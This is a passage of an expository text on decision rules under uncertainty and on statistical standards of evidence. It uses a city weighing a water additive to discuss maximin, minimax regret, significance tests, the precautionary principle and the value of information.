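| Adding the same amount to every option in one state changes nothing | no | no | yes | yes |
| Splitting a state into identical copies changes nothing | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A mixture of two equally good options is no worse than either | yes | no | yes | yes |

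No rule can satisfy all ten conditions. Milnor proved that only the equal-probabilities rule meets both the basic conditions and the first two in the table, and it fails the third.

The second condition can determine whether the city adopts the additive. Suppose there may be a disease outbreak. Without the additive, the city's welfare will be −150 if there is an outbreak and 0 if not. With the additive, it will be −100 if there is an outbreak and −50 if not. The net effect is 50 in an outbreak and −50 otherwise. A city that applies maximin to the net effect does nothing, because −50 is worse than 0. But if it applies maximin to welfare itself, it adopts the additive, because −100 is better than −150. Minimax regret and equal probabilities each lead to the same choice whether the city applies them to the net effect or to welfare.

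The earlier result that maximin favours doing nothing depends on measuring every outcome as a change from the status quo, which makes doing nothing look safe however bad the status quo is. A city that wants to guard against the worst case should compare how bad things could get under each option.

The third condition, about splitting states, looks like a good reason to reject equal probabilities, but keeping it has drawbacks too. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes a theorem of Hurwicz's. Suppose that splitting states makes no difference, that it doesn't matter which state has which value, that preferences are transitive, and that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Then only the best and worst outcomes of an option can affect the choice.

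The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) uses a similar argument in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* to defend equal probabilities. Suppose option P yields 2 in one state and 1 in another, while option Q yields 1 and 2. Someone with no idea which state is likelier should rate them equally. If the second state is split into two copies, P yields 2, 1 and 1, and Q yields 1, 2 and 2. P and Q are still equally good if splitting makes no difference. A third option, R, yields Q's values in a different order (2, 2 and 1), so it is as good as Q and therefore as good as P. But R should also be better than P, because it yields more in the second state and the same in the other two.

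Anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction has to give up one of the assumptions. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule treat P and R as equally good, although R can turn out better than P but never worse. Maximin also gives no reason to adopt an additive that cannot do harm and might do a great deal of good, because the additive's worst outcome is the same as that of doing nothing. Minimax regret gives up both the principle that R is better and the principle that extra options don't change how two options compare. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule must be sensitive to how one divides the states, so this sensitivity is no special objection to assigning equal probabilities.

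The result does not determine which division the city should use. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as different if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but he accepts that this would probably make the number of states extremely large. Schwarz objects with the case of someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all of them black, and must bet on the colour of the next. There are more ways for a raven to be another colour than to be black, so Gustafsson's division seems to imply that one should bet against black.

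Filomeno also rejects the condition about splitting states, but only when people know the full list of possibilities. If two of ten chests lie along one path and eight along the other, merging each group into a single state would discard the only information a treasure hunter has. Filomeno would keep the condition when nobody has such a list, as is probably true for a city with an untested chemical.

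### Whether to assign probabilities anyway

Schwarz argues that people should always assign probabilities because every rule for deciding without them is terrible. He admits that Gustafsson's theorem does not prove that every such rule is terrible, because philosophers have disputed several of its conditions and giving one up may not always be terrible. He also thinks some versions of the equal-probability rule may be acceptable, such as one that gives states equal probability only when the evidence is neutral between them. But he does not count these as rules for deciding without probabilities, since they tell people to form degrees of belief and act on them.

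Savage came to a similar view, although he had proposed minimax regret himself. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statisticians who define probability as long-run frequency. He thought that careful study of which decision rules are worth considering led almost inevitably to personal probabilities. Luce and Raiffa report a theorem that supports him. Under the theorem, any rule that meets certain conditions, none of which refers to ignorance, chooses only options that are best under some prior.

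Manski's first reply to Schwarz would be that the theorem doesn't determine which prior to use. Under his "law of decreasing credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. If a city has no credible basis for a prior, Manski would rather it use a rule that does reasonably well in every possible state. In the additive example, a uniform prior on the additive's cost made the mean net effect 0, while a uniform prior on the concentration of a by-product made it about 17. If the city picked one of these priors because it needed some prior, its decision would depend on which variable it chose to treat as uniform.

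Luce and Raiffa describe a related doubt about working out people's probabilities by asking them to compare bets and then revise their answers until they are consistent. Critics suspect that if people could forget their answers and start again, they might well end up with quite different probabilities.

There are strong objections both to using probabilities and to doing without them. Probability estimates that would change from one day to the next are a poor basis for treating a whole city. But someone who rejects them must accept either a rule that ignores most of the possible outcomes or one whose result can change when a bad option is added to the choices.

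In 1952 the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise for a decision-maker who has a prior but does not fully trust it. The decision-maker finds the smallest maximum regret achievable, decides how much more is tolerable, and chooses the option that is best under the prior among those whose maximum regret stays within that limit.

For the additive with a net effect between −100 and 50, the smallest achievable maximum regret is about 33. Suppose the city tentatively assumes that all values in the range are equally likely, so the mean is −25, and will tolerate a regret of up to 40. To stay within that limit, it must treat between 20% and 40% of its residents. Because the mean is negative, treating fewer people is better under that assumption, so the city treats 20%. If it trusted the assumption more, it could accept a higher limit and treat fewer people. With a limit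 of 50, it would treat nobody.

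## How much evidence to require before leaving the status quo

Rules such as maximin and minimax regret use only the bounds on the net effect, but often there are also some data. Suppose the city runs a trial of the additive, which estimates N at +20 units with a standard error of 20. If the city repeated the trial many times, the estimates would scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 20. The estimate favours the additive, but an additive with no net effect would produce an estimate at least this high 16% of the time. The city would reject the additive if it required significance at the conventional 5% level in a one-sided test, because the estimate would have to be above 33.

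Such a test follows the custom of treating it as worse to wrongly adopt an intervention than to wrongly refuse one, and one can calculate how much worse. Manski rejects this custom.

### The weight implied by a significance test

For a given true net effect, a decision rule's regret is the probability that the rule chooses wrongly multiplied by the loss from the wrong choice, as *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) explains. If N is really −10 and a rule adopts the additive 30% of the time, its regret is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

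The simplest rule is to adopt the additive if the estimate is above zero. With a standard error of 20, this rule's regret is largest when N is about 15 or −15. The city then makes the wrong choice 23% of the time, so the regret is 3.4 units. No other rule has a smaller maximum regret, so a city that applies plain minimax regret would use this one.

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, considered the largest regret from adopting an inferior innovation separately from the largest regret from rejecting a superior one. A planner who thinks wrongful adoption is K times as bad as wrongful rejection multiplies the first maximum by K, then chooses the cutoff that minimizes the larger of that product and the second maximum. Raising the cutoff lowers the first maximum and raises the second, so the best cutoff makes K times the first equal to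 the second. The table applies this to the city's trial.

| Rule | Estimate needed | Largest regret from wrongly adopting | Largest regret from wrongly refusing | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign (50% test) | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 34% test | 8 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 3 |
| 5% test | 33 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 102 |
| 1% test | 47 | 0.03 | 25.3 | 970 |

A city that insists on a 5% test therefore acts as if losing a unit by wrongly adopting the additive were about 102 times as bad as losing one by wrongly refusing it. If the additive is really worth 29 units, the city will refuse it 58% of the time.

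Textbooks sometimes give much smaller weights on harmful adoptions: 19 for a 5% test and 99 for a 1% test. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) explains that these weights ignore the size of the mistake. A 5% test passes 5% of additives whose net effect is zero, but adopting one of those loses nothing. An additive with a net effect of −20 passes only 0.4% of the time. Only a very large weight on harmful adoptions could justify a test that prevents them so thoroughly.

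Few people would defend a weight of 102 if asked directly, but a strict cutoff may have another justification. Suppose base rates suggest that similar additives have an average net effect of −10, with a standard deviation of 10. Once the city shrinks its estimate towards that average, it would need an original estimate above 40 to expect any gain, even if it weighed gains and losses equally. If the standard deviation were 20, an estimate above 10 would be enough. A city that wants a strict standard for this reason should state its beliefs about similar additives, because the 5% convention isn't based on them.

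The city could also treat a fraction of residents that rises smoothly with the estimate, rather than use a sharp cutoff. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) describes such a rule from Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, who minimize the largest average squared regret, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. With an estimate of +20, one standard error above zero, their rule would give the additive to 92% of residents.

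### Strict tests as a deterrent

In these calculations, the quality of the additive does not depend on the test. Tetenov's 2014 paper drops this assumption and offers a better defence of strict tests. Companies often know more about their products than regulators do, and they profit from approval even if the product is useless, so a lenient test could attract bad proposals.

Suppose a trial costs a company $1 million and approval would be worth $20 million to it. If a useless additive had a 10% chance of passing, the trial would return $2 million on average, so the company would run it even knowing the additive was useless. If the chance were below 5%, the trial would lose money on average, so the company would not run it. In general, the regulator can deter useless proposals by keeping the chance that a useless product passes below the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval.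 Repeating the trial until one succeeds does not help the company, because it has to pay each time.

The right level therefore depends on the product. In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), Tetenov estimates this level for the large final-stage trials of new drugs. For an average drug, these trials cost about $119 million and approval was worth about $802 million, so an error rate of up to 15% would be a sufficient deterrent. The best-selling tenth of drugs earned 5.5 times as much, which lowers the maximum to 2.7%. On these numbers, a single 5% test is stricter than necessary for the average drug but too lenient for the best-selling ones.

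This defence relies on a pessimistic view of what companies would propose. Tetenov shows that a regulator with a prior about the quality of proposals would always set a lower bar than the fully deterrent one, accepting a few slightly harmful products in exchange for more good ones. The two standards converge as the regulator becomes nearly certain that a proposal is bad. If the city thinks of the additive itself and pays for its own trial, it has nobody to deter, so this reason for a strict test does not apply.

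### Data from somewhere else

So far, the trial has measured the additive's net effect in this city, with some sampling error. Now suppose a neighbouring city ran the trial instead. Its pipes and residents are different, so the additive's net effect here may differ from its effect there by up to k units in either direction. A larger trial there would reduce the sampling error but not k.

Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, found the minimax regret rule for problems of this kind. They also include trials in which many participants did not follow their assigned treatment. Opocher sets out the rule for normally distributed errors. Let σ be the standard error of the trial, and let the net effect lie between −100 and 100 as before:

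- If k is at most √(π/2) × σ, or about 1.25σ, follow the sign of the estimate.
- If k is larger than that but below 100, randomize, with a higher chance of adoption when the estimate is higher.
- If k is 100 or more, ignore the data and adopt with probability one half.

In the middle zone, the probability of adoption is Φ(E/v), where E is the estimate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and v² = 2k²/π − σ². "Randomize" can mean drawing lots for the whole city with this probability or treating this fraction of the residents. The results below are for a standard error of 20 and an estimate of +20.

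| Largest difference between the cities (k) | What to do | Share treated |
|---|---|---|
| up to 25 | follow the sign | 100% |
| 50 | randomize | 72% |
| 80 | randomize | 63% |
| 100 or more | ignore the data | 50% |

The boundary at 1.25σ comes from how regret changes as the true effect next door, s, rises slightly above zero. If the city follows the sign of the estimate, it adopts the additive with probability Φ(s/σ), but the net effect here could be as low as s − k, so the regret is (k − s)Φ(s/σ). At s = 0 this equals k/2. Raising s slightly reduces the possible loss but increases the chance of adopting. The second effect is larger if k is above 1.25σ, so the regret rises above k/2. Randomizing makes adoption less sensitive to the estimate and keeps the maximum at k/2.

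A more precise trial gives the city more reason to randomize. With k = 20, the city should follow the sign of the estimate if the standard error is 20 but randomize if it is 10, because sampling error already works like a lottery. When the estimate is noisy, following its sign varies the choice enough to hedge against differences between the cities, but when it is precise, the city has to add that variation deliberately.

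*Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) notes that once k is above 1.25σ, the smallest achievable maximum regret is k/2. If k is 50, this is 25 units, however large the neighbour's trial was. Reducing it further requires evidence about how the two cities differ.

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) extended the rule to many kinds of data and applied it to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. The government had scored 293 villages and built schools in the 132 with the highest scores. Comparing villages just above and just below the cutoff shows the effect of a school near the cutoff, but the effect may differ in villages with lower scores. Yata asked whether to build schools in the top 20% of the villages that had missed out, assuming a limit on how quickly enrolment could change with the score. Under the rule, expansion was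 not cost-effective for a plausible range of limits.

Opocher doubts that randomized rules have much practical use, because it is hard to imagine a policymaker drawing lots to decide whether a whole population receives an intervention. A city that cannot limit an intervention to some of its districts has the same difficulty.

### When the data cannot settle the sign

In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) asked what the standard criteria imply for problems like this one. They assumed throughout that the estimates have normally distributed errors of known size and that welfare changes in proportion to the fraction of people treated.

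The first theorem is about dominated rules. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well on average whatever the truth is, and better in at least one case. If the trial measures the city's own net effect, every rule except simple cutoffs is dominated. The theorem covers cases where, over a whole range of true effects next door, the net effect here could be either positive or negative. In such cases no rule is dominated, not even adopting the additive only if the neighbour's trial went badly.

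To see why, suppose that rule A is never worse than rule B. Consider any true effect at the neighboring site that is compatible with either a positive or a negative net effect here. Rule A must lead to adoption at least as often as B because the net effect here could be positive, and no more often because it could be negative. The two rules therefore lead to adoption equally often at every such value. With normally distributed errors, this is possible only if they are the same rule.

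The assumption about errors matters. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the error cannot exceed 1 unit and the net effect is within 1 unit of the effect the trial measures. An estimate above 2 then guarantees that the intervention does no harm on balance, and an estimate below −2 guarantees that it does no good. A rule that treats everyone in the first case, no one in the second, and half the population otherwise dominates always treating half.

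The fact that a rule is undominated is only a very weak reason to use it. The perverse rule above does well only if the additive's effect in the city has the opposite sign from its effect next door. The city may have good reason to doubt this, but it needs a further criterion, or a prior, to reject the rule.

The second theorem shows that maximin often keeps the status quo regardless of the data, even if they come from a large trial in the city itself. This happens when the lowest possible welfare under the status quo is no lower in cases where the intervention would help than in cases where it would not. The condition always holds if welfare under the status quo is known. In the cases where the intervention would not help, no rule can do better than doing nothing, so no rule can have a better worst case.

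The condition fails in the earlier example of a possible disease outbreak, because the worst outcome under the status quo was an outbreak, and that is when the additive would help. Maximin therefore favours the status quo only when the intervention would not improve on the worst that could happen without it.

Under the stronger assumptions of the third theorem, minimax regret has infinitely many solutions. Every possible state of the world must have a mirror image with benefits and harms exchanged, any mixture of two possible states must also be possible, and both the net effect and what the trial measures must depend linearly on the state. The range of possible net effects must also be wide compared with the sampling error. The neighbour's trial meets these conditions when k is above 1.25σ.

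Montiel Olea and colleagues found another rule, which randomizes less than Stoye's. It treats nobody if the estimate is very low, everybody if it is very high, and a fraction that rises steadily with the estimate in between. With k = 50 and a standard error of 20, the two rules compare as follows.

| Estimate from next door | Share treated under Stoye's rule | Share treated under the rule that randomizes less |
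|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +20 | 72% | 70% |
| +50 | 93% | 100% |
| +80 | 99% | 100% |

Both rules, and any mixture of them, have a maximum regret of 25, so there are infinitely many solutions, none of which is a simple cutoff. Two planners can therefore both follow minimax regret and still act differently on the same data.

Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the second rule because policymakers may find it hard to treat only some people. It also has a more natural interpretation. If the estimate is +20, k is 50 and we ignore sampling error, N lies between −30 and 70. The earlier formula U/(U + L) gives 70/100, or 70%, almost exactly the same as this rule. The rule never randomizes when the whole range is on one side of zero.

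Stoye's rule lacks that property. Suppose k is 50, the standard error is 5, and the estimate is +65. The net effect is above zero even after the usual allowance for sampling error, yet the rule leaves 5% of residents untreated. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) criticizes minimax regret more generally on such grounds. A planner who fixes a rule before seeing the data guards against every possible truth, including those the data later make implausible, so the choice can look irrational once the data are in. The paper favours first using the data to narrow the range of possible truths, then applying minimax regret to those that remain.

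### The precautionary principle

Early official versions of the precautionary principle were arguments for acting without strong evidence, although policymakers often cite the principle when they demand strong evidence of safety. Restricting an existing discharge is an intervention, and in 1987 governments meeting about the North Sea agreed that they might need to control dangerous discharges before there was clear scientific evidence of harm.

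The precautionary principle has more than twenty definitions. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), a paper on regulating artificial intelligence, ranks three of them by strictness.

| Version | Example | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rio Declaration, 1992: uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage | Not specified |
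| Strong | Wingspread Statement, 1998: take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established the cause | On whoever proposes the activity |
| Super-strong | Blackwelder, 2002: prevent an activity that risks significant damage until science shows that the damage will not occur | On whoever proposes the activity, who must provide complete proof |

The labels "weak" and "strong" are not standard. In *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation*, Fischer and Ghelardi (2016) describe the weak version as allowing precaution and the strong version as requiring it. They also read the Rio Declaration as lifting the burden of proof from those who take protective measures, whereas Kaivanto finds no mention of that burden in it.

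A standard of proof implies a weight on wrongful adoption, much as a significance test does. If wrongful adoption and wrongful rejection would cause equally large losses, requiring a 99% probability of benefit means treating wrongful adoption as 99 times as bad. Requiring certainty makes the weight infinite. A trial with normally distributed errors can never provide certainty, so under the super-strong version the city would refuse the additive whatever the trial's results.

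The strong versions can also forbid inaction. Suppose the additive might cause liver damage, while the untreated water might be causing an illness that the additive would prevent. The company cannot prove that using the additive is safe, and the water department cannot prove that supplying untreated water is safe. If both count as activities that threaten health, the principle forbids both. Fischer and Ghelardi give the example of nuclear power. Building new plants creates radioactive waste and may help nuclear weapons spread, while not building them may mean burning more coal.

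A defender could apply the principle only to new activities. That would give a clear answer by assuming that the status quo deserves protection. The city would then refuse an additive that might do serious harm, even if the illness it would prevent were worse than that harm.

Fischer and Ghelardi would instead assign the burden of proof according to the intervention's purpose. They would require doctors to show that a new treatment works, because it may add harm. But for a measure designed to prevent harm, such as advice about unsafe sex, they would put the burden on those who want to leave things as they are. They think it safe to assume that most such measures do no harm, so the remaining question is whether they are worth the money. They mention that NICE, the British body that evaluates health care, left gardening out of its recommendations for older people's mental health for lack of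 evidence, although nobody seriously believes that gardening would harm people who want to do it.

This seems reasonable for gardening, but good intentions are a poor guide to which measures are harmless. Sensible people also thought Scared Straight and the heart drugs in CAST were safe until trials showed otherwise. Fischer and Ghelardi do accept that a preventive measure can itself cause harm, and that it is then unclear which choice is cautious.

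Kaivanto proposes keeping only the weak version of the principle and counting the costs of both mistakes. If the evidence cannot distinguish safe innovations from dangerous ones at all, a regulator should block an innovation when wrongly allowing it has the higher expected cost, and allow it when wrongly blocking it does. The two expected costs are equal for the additive under the symmetric prior, so this version of the principle gives no reason to refuse it. When the evidence is informative and the costs are not too unequal, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

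Some advocates of innovation reverse the burden of proof. Kaivanto quotes Adam Thierer's view that new technologies should be allowed by default unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. This rule has the same weakness as the strong precautionary principle. If nobody has measured the additive's harms, nobody can make that case, so the city would adopt the additive out of ignorance.

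### Counting harm above benefit

People also cite "First, do no harm" as a reason to demand more of an intervention. Some statisticians have turned it into a utility function that gives harm to one person more weight than an equal benefit to another. The utility of a treatment then depends on what would have happened to each patient without it.

Giving harm more weight than benefit differs from Tetenov's weight on wrongful adoption, which applies only when the city misjudges the sign of N and so matters less as the evidence improves. Suppose the city knows that the additive would do 60 units of good to some residents and 40 units of harm to others. Tetenov's planner would adopt it at any K, because it knows that N is 20. If harm counts double, the additive scores 60 − 80 = −20, and the city should refuse it even with perfect information.

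Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show how such a utility can go wrong. A player has to take part in a game with a six-chamber gun that has one bullet in it, and can switch to a seven-chamber gun that also has one bullet. Switching lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the outcomes of the two games are independent, there are two cases in which switching makes a difference:

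- The player would die with the first gun and live with the second, with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42.
- The player would live with the first gun and die with the second, with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42.

If a life saved counts as 1 and a death caused counts as −2, switching scores 6/42 − 10/42 = −4/42, so keeping the more dangerous gun has the higher expected utility. The same is true for any weight on harm above 6/5.

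Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the problem to treating the result of each spin as a fixed fact about the player. They propose using the player's chance of survival under each option instead. Switching raises that chance from 5/6 to 6/7 for every player, so it harms nobody and scores higher under the utility function.

They contrast roulette with a snakebite that is fatal without treatment. The current antidote fails in the sixth of patients who have one genetic condition, and a new one fails in the seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. Nobody can tell in advance who has either condition. Among 42 typical patients, 7 die with the current antidote and 6 with the new one, but 5 of those 6 would have survived with the current one. The probabilities are the same as in roulette, but switching antidotes takes away particular people's chance of surviving. Someone might reasonably object to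 that, even though one more person dies if the current antidote is kept.

The line between the two cases is not always clear. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but could instead lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7. The outcome is fixed for each customer, as with the snakebite, but the difference between the groups is as arbitrary as a spin of the cylinder. They conclude that the right calculation depends on why one wanted to count harm more heavily.

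*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends these utilities by applying the same numbers to a bail decision. 5/6 of arrestees avoid rearrest if the court releases them, and 6/7 do if it demands cash bail. A judge who still prefers release no longer seems irrational. But the burden of cash bail could by itself justify accepting slightly more rearrests, so the example is weak evidence for giving extra weight to harm.

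Medical tradition supports the strict maxim "first, do no harm" less than its popularity suggests. *The Application Matters*, a post on Gelman's blog, points out that the phrase is not in the Hippocratic Oath and may date only from the seventeenth century. The Hippocratic writings do contain related advice to doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm". The post also quotes the physician Louis Lasagna, who warned that following the maxim literally would deny everyone important treatment, since only inert remedies are sure to be harmless.

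Counting harm more heavily also makes it harder to settle the decision with evidence. A trial can measure the death rate under each option, but it cannot show which patients would have died under both, because each patient receives only one. If all we know is that switching lowers the death rate from 1/6 to 1/7, switching could kill anywhere from 0 to 6 of every 42 patients. With harm counted double, its score could be anywhere from +1 to −5 per 42 patients. Even with unlimited trial data, we would know that switching saves lives on balance but not whether its score is positive.

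## What it is worth to measure first

Before a city needs a standard of evidence for judging a trial, it has to decide whether the trial is worth paying for. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa worked out the theory around 1960. Ronald Howard extended it in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

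Howard started from the idea that the amount of information in a message is a poor guide to its worth. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, the amount of information depends only on probabilities. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information, but only news of the loss is worth paying to hear in advance.

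### Perfect information

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the best choice without the information, and its expected value.
2. For each result the study might give, find the best choice and its expected value given that result.
3. Average these values, weighting each by the probability of the result.
4. Subtract the value from step 1.

Under the symmetric prior, using the additive and doing nothing both have an expected value of 0. If a perfect study revealed N, the city would use the additive only when N was positive. That would happen half the time, with an average gain of about 33 units. The other half of the time, the city would do nothing and get 0. The average is 16.7 units, so that is the most the city should pay for the study.

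Howard imagined buying this knowledge from a clairvoyant. No real study can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer. Howard compared the idea to the Carnot engine, the ideal against which engineers judge real engines.

For a choice between acting and not acting, the value of perfect information also equals the chance that the choice made without it is wrong, multiplied by the average loss when it is wrong. For the additive, that is one half times 33. Information therefore has no value if it cannot change the choice. Suppose the city expects a net effect of −30, and a test will either raise that expectation to −10 or lower it to −50. The city will refuse the additive in both cases, so it should not pay for the test, however much it would learn about the chemistry.

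The 16.7 figure assumes that gains and losses offset each other unit for unit. With the curved utility used earlier, N − N²/400, perfect information raises expected utility by 14.6, and the most the city should pay for it is 15.3 units. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in expected utility from the buying price, and advises against using the increase to compare information across different decisions when attitudes to risk matter.

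### Measuring only the benefit or only the cost

Studies usually measure only some of the unknown quantities. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* uses the term "partial perfect information" for learning one quantity exactly. The unmeasured quantities still enter the calculation. *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* explains that one can replace them with their means when the net benefit is linear in them and they are independent of what the study measures.

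If the city learns B but not C, the additive's expected net effect is B − 50. The city uses the additive if B is above 50, which happens half the time and brings an average gain of 25, so learning the benefit is worth 12.5 units. By the same argument, learning only the cost is also worth 12.5 units.

Learning both the benefit and the cost is worth 16.7, less than the 25 you would get by adding the values of measuring each alone. The second measurement adds only 4.2 because the first often nearly settles whether to intervene. If the benefit is 90, the cost exceeds it only a tenth of the time, and then by 5 on average, so measuring the cost is worth 0.5. But if the benefit is 50, measuring the cost is worth 12.5.

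This is a reason to measure in sequence. If each measurement costs 4 units, a city that commits to both in advance gains only about 0.2 from the second. If it instead measures the benefit first, and measures the cost only when the benefit is between about 28 and 72, it gains about 1.7 from having the option of a second measurement.

Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 1.25, and its expected profit is 27/96. Knowing its own cost would add 1/96, knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, and knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum. The example also shows that how uncertain a quantity is is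 a poor guide to whether it deserves a study. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the company's cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much, because it lets the company decide whether to win the contract, which knowing only its own cost does not.

All the figures for the additive assume that the city uses the mean for the quantity it has not measured. If it instead measures the benefit and treats the unmeasured cost as zero, it will use the additive whatever the study finds, because the benefit is never negative. It then gains 25 on average when B is above 50 and loses 25 on average when B is below 50. Its expected net effect is 0, the same as without the study, and it has also paid for the study. The same measurement would be worth 12.5 units if the city entered 50 for the cost.

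Counting only the benefits can be worse than doing nothing. If the dosing equipment alone costs 10 units, so that C lies between 10 and 100, a city that ignores the costs will always act and will lose 5 units on average. Anyone who relies on medical reviews that measure a treatment's benefit but not its harms is in the same position, and most of the reviews that Howick and colleagues examined were of this kind. A city that counts only the costs will never act, so a study of the costs is worthless to it because the results can't change its decision.

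### A formula for the bell curve

If uncertainty about N follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value of perfect information has a short formula:

σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where z = |μ|/σ.

φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace the integral behind the formula to Raiffa and Schlaifer. With perfect information, the decision-maker gets N when N is positive and 0 otherwise. If μ is negative, the choice without information is to do nothing, which yields 0, so the value of the information is the average of that payoff, σφ(z) − σz(1 − Φ(z)). If μ is positive, the choice without information is to intervene, which yields μ on average, and subtracting μ from the average payoff with perfect information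 gives the same expression.

With σ = 40, the values are as follows.

| Expected net effect (μ) | Chance that the choice made without information is wrong | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.0 |
| 20 or −20 | 31% | 7.9 |
| 40 or −40 | 16% | 3.3 |
| 80 or −80 | 2% | 0.3 |

Measuring first is worth most when the expected net effect, μ, is zero. The city then has no reason to prefer either option, and whichever it picks will be wrong half the time. As μ moves away from zero, the city has more reason to favour one option, and its mistakes become rarer and smaller on average. The sign of μ makes no difference, because the city loses as much by refusing a good additive as by using an equally bad one.

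So measuring is worth most when μ is zero, where expected value gives no reason to prefer acting or doing nothing. For a given μ, the value of measuring also rises with σ. When μ is zero, that value is 0.4σ, so doubling the uncertainty doubles the value of removing it.

The formula can be applied to a Canadian trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, which Lee and colleagues reanalyse. If a year of healthy life is valued at $50,000, treatment with three drugs had an expected net benefit of −$2,668 per patient compared with one drug, with a standard deviation of $4,645. That gives z = 0.57 and a value of perfect information of about $820 per patient. The trial also tested a combination of two drugs. Including it raises the value to $1,019, because doctors have one more option they might switch to. A method that resampled the patients' data without assuming a bell curve gave $976.

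Lee and colleagues warn that the formula can mislead when the bell curve fits badly, and rare disasters are an obvious case. Suppose an additive has a 99% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 1% chance of doing 890 units of harm. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 90, so the formula gives about 35 units. The correct figure is 8.9, since perfect information would let the city avoid a loss of 890 one time in a hundred. The error is small for the additive in the running example, where the formula gives 16.3 with the exact standard deviation of 40.8 and the true value is 16.7.

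### What an imperfect trial is worth

A real trial gives an estimate with some error, and this kind of evidence is usually called "sample information." The method for valuing it is the same, except that the city acts on its revised expectation instead of on the truth.

If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 40, and the trial's error also has a standard deviation of 40, the shrinkage formula gives the prior and the trial equal weight, so the city's revised expectation is half the trial's estimate. Before the trial, that estimate has mean 0 and a standard deviation of √(40² + 40²), or 56.6, so the revised expectation has a standard deviation of half that, or 28.3. The city will use the additive if the revised expectation is positive. By the same formula as before, with μ = 0 and 28.3 in place of σ, the trial is worth 0.4 × 28.3, or 11.3 units, which is 71% of the 16.0 units that perfect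 knowledge would be worth.

Making the trial larger brings diminishing returns, because halving the error takes four times as many people. Suppose the smallest trial in the table costs half a unit and the cost grows with the number of people.

| Size of trial | Standard deviation of error | Value of the trial | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 7.1 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 40 | 11.3 | 2 | 9.3 |
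| 16 | 20 | 14.3 | 8 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 10 | 15.5 | 32 | −16.5 |

The smallest trial's error is twice the prior's standard deviation, but the trial still provides almost half the value of perfect knowledge. The largest trial is worth less than it costs. A city willing to run only the most precise study would therefore run none and miss a gain of 9.3 units.

A trial is worth much less to a city that already expects a net benefit or a net loss. If the prior mean is −20, the trial with an error of 40 is worth 4.0 units, about half of the 7.9 that perfect information would be worth. A noisy estimate outweighs that prior only if it is strongly positive, which seldom happens.

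### Setting the value against the price

Once somebody learns what the additive does, everyone who might drink it benefits from the knowledge. So the value of a study grows with the number of people whose treatment depends on it, while its cost mostly doesn't. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients* shows how health economists usually calculate this value. They multiply the value per patient by the number of eligible patients, assume the decision will matter for some period (five years in this paper), and discount later years (by 3.5% a year in this paper).

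Suppose one unit of net effect is worth $1 per resident per year, the city has 200,000 residents, and the decision matters for ten years. With the same discount rate, the trial with an error of 40 is worth $18.8 million if its results arrive at once. If they take two years and the city leaves the water unchanged while it waits, only eight years of better decisions remain, and the trial is worth $14.5 million. That is still far more than a trial costing $1 million. For a village of 500 people, the same trial is worth about $36,000, so the village should not pay $1 million to run it. It could still share the cost with other villages or use the city's results.

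Delay has a further price when the additive looks good. If the prior mean is +20, the trial is worth about $5.1 million after the two-year wait. But two years without the additive cost the city $7.6 million in expected benefit, so it does better to use the additive now than to hold it back until the trial reports. With a mean of zero this second cost vanishes, because the city expects to lose nothing by doing without. (Whether it can learn while using the additive, or by simply waiting, is another matter.)

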